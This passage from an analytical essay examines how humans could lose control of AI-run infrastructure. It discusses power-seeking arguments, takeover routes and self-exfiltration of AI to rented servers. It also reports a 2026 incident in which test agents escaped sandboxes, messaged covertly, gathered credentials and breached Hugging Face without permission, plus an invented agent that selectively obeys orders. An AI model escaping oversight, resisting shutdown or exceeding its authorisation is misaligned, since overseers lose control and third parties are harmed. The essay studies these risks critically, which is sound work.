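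The early part of this story is easy to believe, as Critch says, because the market forces in it are familiar. The later part has less support. Critch says the courts fail because antitrust law depends on whether consumers are worse off, which is hard to show when goods are cheap. But regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power can ground an aircraft or close a plant for safety reasons, regardless of prices. Critch also doesn't explain why a company's buildings would be well defended against its own board. Finally, the story requires a network of factories that could keep running without human input, and whether that is possible is a separate engineering question.

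### Do states and markets serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and explain why nobody with power might want to reverse it. They claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people make deliberate choices, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People seldom notice how much they benefit from this dependence, because no society has ever been without it.

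In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of this problem. In the mild form, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe form, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, and markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure that keeps people alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to pay for basic needs.

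People can lose influence over a utility even when it works as intended. Suppose a water utility's owner has told the AI agent running it to maximise revenue, and an automated factory offers three times what the town pays for water. The agent follows its instructions exactly and sends the water to the factory. The town's residents can't override this decision because they never operated the utility, and had influence over it only as its best customers.

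Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that could rely on AI instead of their citizens to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and are less answerable to their citizens because they need less from them. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse an order and software might not. The comparison with oil states is the closest this part of the argument comes to evidence, but it shows only a tendency. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Democratic governments also treat pensioners rather well, largely because they vote, even though most of them no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working relatives and once paid taxes themselves, and that nobody knows how long votes would count for much if they were all that citizens had to offer.

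Kulveit and colleagues point out that one obvious remedy, having the state tax AI companies and share out the money, would leave citizens dependent on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

### Armies, weapons and shorter decisions

Military competition is harsher than competition between ports, because a country that falls behind may lose a war. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside describe an AI race in which a government would rather accept some risk of global catastrophe than face defeat. If its rival reasons the same way, both run the risk and neither gains an advantage. Hendrycks and his coauthors also fear a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other and turn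 an accident into a conflict before any officer can step in, much as trading programs helped drive share prices down within minutes in May 2010.

In war, an enemy tries to worsen the problem of speed that Wiener described. A person can lose control this way even while approving every strike. An officer who has to approve 100 proposed targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to check an address. At a congressional hearing in Washington in September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not ensure human control, because AI that identifies and recommends targets leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

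American policy allows a weapon to sense, decide and act without a person approving each strike. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

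In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026).

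Some American legislators want firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have a fail-safe for manual control and to let people supervise and stop them. Operators would receive enough data to monitor the weapons, and the military would record how the weapons chose their targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose nuclear targets. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office that would test these weapons by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any change to its directive on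 autonomous weapons within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that works by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The parties instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*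 (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the result. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

This is fairly good evidence that rivalry speeds up automation and makes it hard to agree on common limits. It is weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control. A drone that chooses its own target can do terrible, irreversible harm, but it lands or crashes when its battery runs out, and its owners decide whether to launch another. The software behind it could be much harder to give up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as weapons. An army that had planned around such software for ten years, and had trained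 no staff to do the job without it, would be like the port with no drivers, except that an enemy might attack as soon as the army switched the software off.

### Who would pay to keep a way back?

Many people have reasons to resist this, starting with owners. If the port's agent fails and there is no crew, the owner loses money every day. The crew costs 4% of revenue, about as much as 15 days of lost business a year. If the port would shut for 30 days once every ten years without them, it would lose an average of three days a year, so the owner would save money by dismissing them, even with no competitors. If the agent failed more often, or the crew cost less, the owner would keep them.

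Owners count only their own losses, however. If every port on the coast uses the same agent and they all stop together, shops run out of food and factories run out of parts, but the ports don't bear those losses. Insurers can charge more to a port with no crew, which gives ports a useful incentive to keep one while failures come one at a time. But if all the ports claimed in the same week, an insurer might be unable to pay, so it has a reason to exclude such an event from the policy. Commercial caution is therefore weakest against the correlated failure that worries Christiano.

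A regulator can fill this gap by requiring both ports to keep a human crew, so that neither can undercut the other by dismissing its workers. Critch's third story contains the standard objection, that business moves to countries with looser rules. This is a real problem for factories and to some extent for ports, but much less for electricity and water, because a town can't move its water pumping abroad. Some of the systems people depend on most are therefore the ones where a government could most easily require that people be able to take back control.

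Whether governments would want to take back control depends partly on voters. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out most of politics. He finds that the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In both, societies slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He would instead expect movements against AI, countermovements, and countries adopting AI at very different speeds. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

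The criticism is fair up to a point. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Christiano expects popular demands for reform, and even some states that "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Both consider opposition and predict that it will lose, but neither shows that it must. Jedlička doesn't show that it would win, and the serious social conflict he expects could itself do a lot of damage.

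Past automation seems to support those who doubt that people will lose control. Building owners stopped employing lift attendants and telephone companies stopped employing switchboard operators, but people kept authority over the equipment. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to judge the results. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. If AI systems take over the judging too, these precedents are weaker evidence that people will keep control. How much weaker depends on whether organisations keep people who can check the work, and nothing in the technology prevents them from doing so.

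Opposing AI control becomes more expensive the longer people wait. In the second year of AI operation, the port can preserve its ability to return to human control by paying a crew who already know the cranes. By the twentieth year, it would have to find someone who can teach the job and close its berths during the training.

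## How could an AI without a body take control of physical things?

In the example of the port with no crane drivers, the AI agent never disobeys anyone. Other authors fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. For that to happen, an AI system would need a reason to work against its owners and a way to move physical objects, and the machine Turing imagined, which communicated by typewriter, had neither.

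### Why almost any goal could make power useful

In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote two papers on what he called the "basic drives" of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis while he was a philosopher at Oxford. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but they file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want. The argument runs roughly as follows:

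1. An AI system makes plans to achieve some goal that lies in the future.
2. For almost any such goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognise this.
4. Therefore such a system will probably try to stay on, protect its goal and gather resources, unless something in its goal or its training prevents it.

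Bostrom also holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If he is right, people can't count on a very intelligent system to drop a foolish goal.

The agent at the pumping station, for example, has the goal of keeping the town supplied at a low electricity bill. If staff switch it off for a week, the bill will probably rise. If they retrain it to keep a bigger fire reserve, the bill will rise permanently, which is a worse result by the agent's current goal. More computing time would improve its price forecasts. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the shutdown and the retraining and to obtain the computing time, even if it has no fear of death or interest in ruling anyone.

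In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) suggests thinking of an agent's power as the number of options open to it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Switching the agent off leads to one of them, and leaving it on lets it choose among the other nine. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, nine agents in ten do better by staying on. But this result assumes that each goal is equally likely, and engineers don't choose goals at random. They can try to train every agent to make shutting down when ordered its top priority.

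The idea has some experimental support. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith considers this a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. He grants that the setting was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, whereas the developer of a real agent presumably would.

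Carlsmith also doesn't think that misalignment always leads to a search for power. He imagines an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns but, during certain storms, supplies only one. This could do a lot of harm, but the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its planning or resist when engineers remove it. Carlsmith suspects that it would be hard to train a capable planner to behave this way reliably, because it would have to understand the world well and still overlook an effective way to achieve its goal. Most accountants do something similar, though, since they know how to steal from their employers but never seriously consider it.

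In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether Bostrom's thesis holds for agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, towards preserving their desires. These biases make some choices more likely, but they are much weaker than a plan to seize a physical system such as a power grid.

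In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to people who treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof that AI will seek power. He says the argument assumes a system that pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, whereas current models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. In his view this assumption is doubtful, and only evidence about trained systems can settle it. He still considers a more modest version of the argument plausible, in which AI systems develop many strange behaviours, some of those are persistent and coherent, and some of the persistent ones are destructive.

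A person might deliberately build an AI system to destroy humanity. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern machine learning, describes this as the simplest scenario to understand. Such a system wouldn't need to find a reason to work against people, because its maker would have given it one.

If an AI system did seek power, correcting it would be harder than correcting an ordinary fault. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. Wiener's enchanted broom would have stopped as soon as the apprentice found the right spell, but a power-seeking system would have a reason to keep people from finding a way to stop it.

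### The objection that AI has no body

An AI system that seeks power is still far from having it. It is a computer program, and people new to the subject often object that a program has no arms or legs.

Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to his own view that advanced AI could take over the world. He has in mind millions of copies of a model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He answers that such AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, since people often act on behalf of others they have never met. But people who work for a stranger usually do so because the stranger has money or legal authority, and they can resign. The AI would have to acquire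 and keep such money or authority.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answered the objection that an AI has no body by assuming that the AI would be far more intelligent than humans. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, outlines his scenario. Researchers build an AI that sets off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The AI then prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate and escaping human control if necessary, and finally carries out its plan openly. By then it may have several "superpowers", including hacking, persuasion, strategy and technological research.

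Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with superpowers in strategy and weapons research would therefore win almost by definition, so the question is whether any system could get that far ahead. Bostrom thinks one could because, he argues, slightly better minds gave humans their dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has disputed that claim, and Carlsmith gives the counterexample that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

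Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity, because systems with roughly human abilities could do it if there were enough of them. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. Those copies would form a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population, and their earnings could pay for more copies.

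Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks this would be alarming, and that a population of AI systems without bodies should be alarming for the same reason. But unlike people on another planet, the AI systems depend on humans to supply their electricity and to guard and repair the buildings they run in. Karnofsky also assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity, because he is asking only whether such an attack could succeed.

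Carlsmith's case rests on six premises. The first three are that powerful AI that can plan becomes feasible, that people have strong incentives to build it, and that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The fourth is that some of the dangerous systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. An AI's lack of a body bears on the fifth premise. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and he thinks people might well contain a series of increasingly serious failures.

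Researchers have proposed four general ways for software to affect physical things: paying or persuading people, taking over connected equipment, using robots already in service, and inventing new technology.

### Paying or persuading people

An AI system that needs a valve closed can ask a person to close it, but it needs a way to communicate and something to offer or threaten. Bengio thinks that an AI with "no actual robotic body" could do immense damage by manipulating people. Carlsmith adds payment, promises and blackmail as ways to get people's help, and Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might sincerely promise their helpers better treatment once AI is in charge. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, an AI would have to rely on people for physical work until robots are as dexterous and common as humans.

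An AI could easily get people to do small physical jobs for it. A contractor who receives an ordinary work order from the utility's usual address doesn't need much persuading and won't know that an AI wrote it. This is less plausible for bigger jobs. Building a weapons factory takes hundreds of people, along with permits, deliveries and tax records, and any of those people may ask what the factory is for. The AI could tell them that it will make tractor parts, but then the factory would have to look that way to everyone who works there or inspects it.

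The evidence about persuasion is also weaker than the argument requires. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites evaluations in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was at least as persuasive as people. Changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting an engineer to help overthrow the government. The paper is more convincing about places where power is highly concentrated, because an AI there would only have to win over one ruler, who could order hundreds of engineers to do the work.

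### Taking over connected equipment

Many pumps, breakers and valves can already be operated over a network. To use them, an AI would need a security flaw or a stolen password, enough knowledge of the plant to send sensible commands, and a way to stop the staff from reversing those commands. Bengio argues that AI systems more capable than the largest corporations could clearly cause a catastrophe if they found significant weaknesses in computer security. Karnofsky thinks such weaknesses are widespread.

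Carlsmith replies that an AI's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its time, which other AI systems may help to run. This is more reassuring for a large technology company than for a small water utility. In the Associated Press report *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Barbara Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to fix their software and build defences.

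Breaking into a plant is much easier than keeping control of it. An intruder that gets into a pumping station's systems for an hour can stop the pumps, and might damage them. To run the station for a month against the wishes of its staff, the intruder has to keep them away from the circuit breaker, which is in the same building. Hacking is therefore a more plausible means of sabotage than of takeover. An AI could make it easier to keep control by deceiving the staff, since people don't cut the power when every gauge looks normal. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from malware that showed false readings to technicians at an Iranian nuclear site. In the essay's scenario, an AI eventually deceives the experts who monitor the whole economy in the same way.

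False readings deceive people most effectively about quantities they know only through instruments. A false reading of a water tank's level can go undetected for some time, but residents soon notice when their taps run dry.

### Using robots already in service

An AI that controlled robots could use them to stop people from shutting off the power at the breaker. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles and weapons to be easier for an AI to control than equipment that needs human labour, and considers general-purpose robots especially important. Karnofsky adds that AI systems might not have to break into anything if companies and armies had already put them in charge of large numbers of robots and drones. The systems would only have to all stop cooperating with humans at once.

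An AI could take physical control through robots only if they were numerous, could do many kinds of work, and took commands from the same AI or from AI systems that cooperate. They would also need charging and repair. The self-driving car in Amodei's reply falls well short of this. A hostile AI could carry out a serious attack by using a fleet of them to block roads or injure people, but a car can't change a fuse, guard a substation or repair another car, and after a day or so it needs someone or something to recharge it.

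The danger this route adds depends mostly on how many capable robots people decide to build and whether each can be stopped locally. Karnofsky's scenario therefore relies on the gradual delegation that Christiano and Critch describe, and on AI systems behaving well until there are enough of them to defeat humans.

### Inventing new technology

An AI that can't use existing machines might design better ones. Authors disagree about how exotic these machines would need to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, has often used nanotechnology as his example. If an AI could get a laboratory to make the first microscopic machines, and those could build others from common materials, the AI would need hardly any further human help. Bostrom's 2014 scenario also includes tiny self-copying factories.

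Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put less weight on any one technology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their illustrative story, an AI begins by finding money and human helpers online. They mainly argue that a much more intelligent opponent would win in a way that people can't foresee, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. The comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Even the best chess program would lose to a careful beginner if it had only a king and two pawns against a full set, and an AI with no body, property or legal standing also starts with few resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that intelligence gives practical power only when combined with such things as resources, authority or access.

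An AI could try to gain physical control by inventing new technology, but faster thinking would only partly speed this up, because experiments take place at the speed of the physical world. Suppose a new material takes 200 experiments, one after another, and each needs two days of thought and three days in the laboratory. Human researchers would finish in 1,000 days. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the two days of thought to about half an hour, but the three days in the laboratory would remain, so it would finish in about 604 days, less than twice as fast as the humans.

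A better researcher might also need fewer experiments. If the AI could learn as much from 20 as people do from 200, it would finish in about 60 days. Nobody knows how far intelligence can replace trial and error, but people who find the nanotechnology scenario plausible assume it can replace a great deal. Carlsmith is more cautious, noting that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that factories for computer chips cost billions of dollars.

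*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes how an AI could take control using drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots, without any "magical" technology. In its scenario, an AI starts as an adviser to an AI company, gains influence over rival companies' systems as well, and supplies all the companies with profitable advances. Competition between countries then pushes them to automate their economies and armies with robots that the AI secretly controls. According to the essay, the hardest part is automating the economy, because the AI can't get rid of people while it still depends on their labour.

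The essay compares this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which took guns, steel and disease but no miracles. However, Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies who wanted to defeat the Aztecs for their own reasons, so the conquest is a better precedent for recruiting people than for winning with superior weapons. One commenter objected that the story's last step can't happen if people keep control of the dangerous equipment, such as robot factories and laboratories that could make viruses. That seems right, although in the essay the AI gets its robots because people are competing to hand this equipment over.

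A takeover using molecular machines would need few human helpers and leave little time to respond, but nobody has built any that could do the job. Drones and robots already exist, but using them to take over the world would require years of human cooperation, during which people would have many chances to notice and stop helping. An author who describes a fast takeover by drones and robots has to explain who builds them all and why nobody interferes.

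### "Just unplug it"

Whichever route an AI used, people might still try to switch it off. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this works only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the parts of the system where the activity is happening, and can stop it without creating a greater hazard. All three conditions hold for a single program on a known computer, so an off switch is a very good safeguard in that case.

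Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, argues that the AI might not stay on a known computer. He told Ortutay that it could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there. Its developer would then be unable to shut it down, because the AI would be paying for the service itself or running at the expense of customers who didn't know it was there. From there it might break into more computers or obtain money.

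Taken literally, this is wrong, because the company that owns the rented computer can unplug it too. Aguirre describes a situation in which the people who could unplug it don't know that they should. His reply assumes that the AI can get a working copy of itself out of its developer's computers, that it can find enough suitable hardware, and that its hosts don't notice or don't care. OpenAI's models did break into another company's servers in July 2026, but getting into a server is not the same as moving a large model onto it and running it there.

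John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks the hardware is the main obstacle. He told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centres to run, and that very few places in the world could host them. If so, investigators would have a short list of places to search. But a company needs massive data centres partly because it serves millions of customers at once, and a single copy needs much less. The figure in Karnofsky's calculation, 10¹⁴ operations a second, is within the peak speed of one modern AI chip, although a large model usually needs several chips to hold it in memory. Thickstun's objection applies more to a vast number of escaped copies than to a few, and it will weaken if developers find ways to run equally capable models on smaller machines.

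Finding every copy could be difficult. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, and there are 100 copies in unrelated places, the chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One surviving copy could start to spread again. If Bostrom's argument is right, an AI that can copy itself would have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as another with the same goal survives.

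Karnofsky goes further and imagines AI systems setting up a headquarters. Human allies would rent property and servers for them, so that the site looked like an ordinary business. Alternatively, the AI systems might stay on their developer's computers and fake the records of their activity. In time the headquarters might acquire weapons and become too dangerous to attack, as some small countries are. This scenario again requires a lot of human help, and the authorities would have to remain uncertain about the threat until the site could defend itself.

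To control a physical system, a hidden copy still has to send commands to a machine or a person, and people can block those commands at the receiving end. Staff who suspect that an intruder is operating the pumping station can disconnect the station from the network without knowing where the intruder's computers are. But if the station's own agent works over the same connection and nobody can run the pumps by hand anymore, disconnecting the station will also cut off the town's water.

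## What have failures and attacks on automated infrastructure shown?

Attacks that involved no advanced AI have forced people to disconnect automated equipment and run it by hand. These older cases are the best evidence on how long it takes to regain control of a physical system, because most of the AI incidents of 2026 did not affect physical equipment.

### A uranium plant and a power grid

Stuxnet, the malware that showed false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, also damaged the centrifuges they were monitoring. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. The staff could see that centrifuges were breaking, but they didn't know why until a security firm in Belarus found the malware in June 2010. They could have switched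 the plant off at any time, but had no particular reason to. The damage didn't last, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose in 2010.

Stuxnet is good evidence that software can break equipment while the staff trust their instruments. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because its makers, probably American and Israeli government agencies, designed it for one kind of plant after long preparation, and it couldn't devise anything new after its release.

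On 23 December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. But the attackers had wrecked some of the equipment for operating substations remotely, so the companies worked partly by hand for months. A year later, another attack cut off power equal to about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption. Engineers again restored it by hand, in a little over an hour.

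Both blackouts were short because Ukraine, unlike the port with no crane drivers, still had crews who could restore power by hand. The attackers were people, and they didn't try to stop engineers from retaking the substations, so the blackouts don't show what would happen against an attacker that kept trying to undo their work.

### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Ortutay notes that the outage exposed how much these services depend on a few providers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

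CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to receive a repair over the internet, so someone had to fix each one in person. If that took 15 minutes a machine, the repairs took about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work. Many thousands of people shared the work, so most of the computers were working again within a week. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for about five days.

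The outage was the mildest form of the correlated failure that worries Christiano. Everyone noticed at once, the cause was soon obvious, and the software did nothing to prevent the repair. Even so, recovery took around a hundred times as long as withdrawing the update. The outage involved no AI, so it is not evidence about whether AI would misbehave.

### Perrow and the spread of failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a small fault can grow into a disaster in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that operators can't follow at the time, and tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in between. Perrow argued that any system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its operators can't understand while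 it is happening. He called this a "normal accident" because it results from the way the system is built.

A pumping station with a ten-hour tank is loosely coupled, but an electricity grid has very little slack because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of an Ohio utility, and for over an hour the operators didn't realise they had stopped receiving alarms. Meanwhile, several power lines touched trees and switched off, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After another important line failed, the collapse took about seven minutes and left some 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Most had it back within two days.

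The protective switches on those lines mostly worked as designed. Each one protected its own equipment by disconnecting it, which put more strain on the rest of the grid. A safeguard that protects one machine can therefore help a failure spread.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expect AI to make normal accidents more common by making systems harder to understand. They give an early example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the plant they ran. Some of these worked smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. While the plant was steady, the controller received too little information to keep its estimates of the plant accurate, so the estimates drifted until the controller could no longer keep the plant stable. The oscillation then supplied the missing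 information. Engineers couldn't have found this fault in a short test, because it appeared only after a long period of steady operation.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems for decades without a major accident. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, such organisations tend to have backup equipment, constant training and a shared commitment to safety, and they let the people closest to a problem make decisions. The two views are compatible if accidents are inevitable but rare, since a plant may close before it has one. But this makes Perrow's theory hard to refute, because any safe record could just mean the accident hasn't happened yet. The theory is more useful for identifying where to add slack than for predicting disasters.

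Leveson found that even organisations with good safety records can become complacent. Staff take shortcuts that save time, and when an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again, they no longer know how.

### An invented case, and a lesson about repairs

Barrett and colleagues worked through only one case, an invented one in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Staff order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain word. The agent works out that this would bury the analysts in false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The staff notice and successfully override it, but because they don't understand the process they are correcting, the change makes them more likely to miss a real threat. In another version, the agent predicts which messages the staff will check and follows orders only for those.

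Barrett and colleagues invented this case, so it shows that their method can suggest ways to lose control, but not that any of them happens. They draw a more useful point from Leveson, who studied real accidents and found that organisations tend to address the event that set off an accident but not the weaknesses that allowed it. To find these weaknesses earlier, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, and checks whenever the system changes.

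### How OpenAI's agents entered another company's servers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it ran the agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no general internet access. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

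In May, during training, agents meant to work alone found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. They later found a way to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the messages, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

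On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the messages. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the agents had been doing with the service, so the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. This closely resembles the mistake Leveson described, because OpenAI repaired the service without learning why it had broken.

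According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents were active on Hugging Face's systems from 9 July until 13 July, after the company's security team cut off network access. In those four and a half days, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Its staff stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

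OpenAI took longer to respond. Its agents went on to gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, about eight weeks after its own team had first seen something wrong. The next day, it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

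In terms of Wiener's inequality, nearly all the delay was in noticing and deciding. OpenAI could stop the test runs once it chose to. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to help its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial AI models had blocked this analysis because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely available model on its own computers.

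The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. Most of them already had the answer they needed but believed they also had to prove that they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

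Some of the agents' behaviour fits Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. A few stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. According to OpenAI, though, they were trying to get a better test result, not to ensure their own survival. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others read the same messages and refused to take part.

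The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can act in ways people don't want, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't recover control, because the agents moved no physical equipment and still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### Other agents on the real internet

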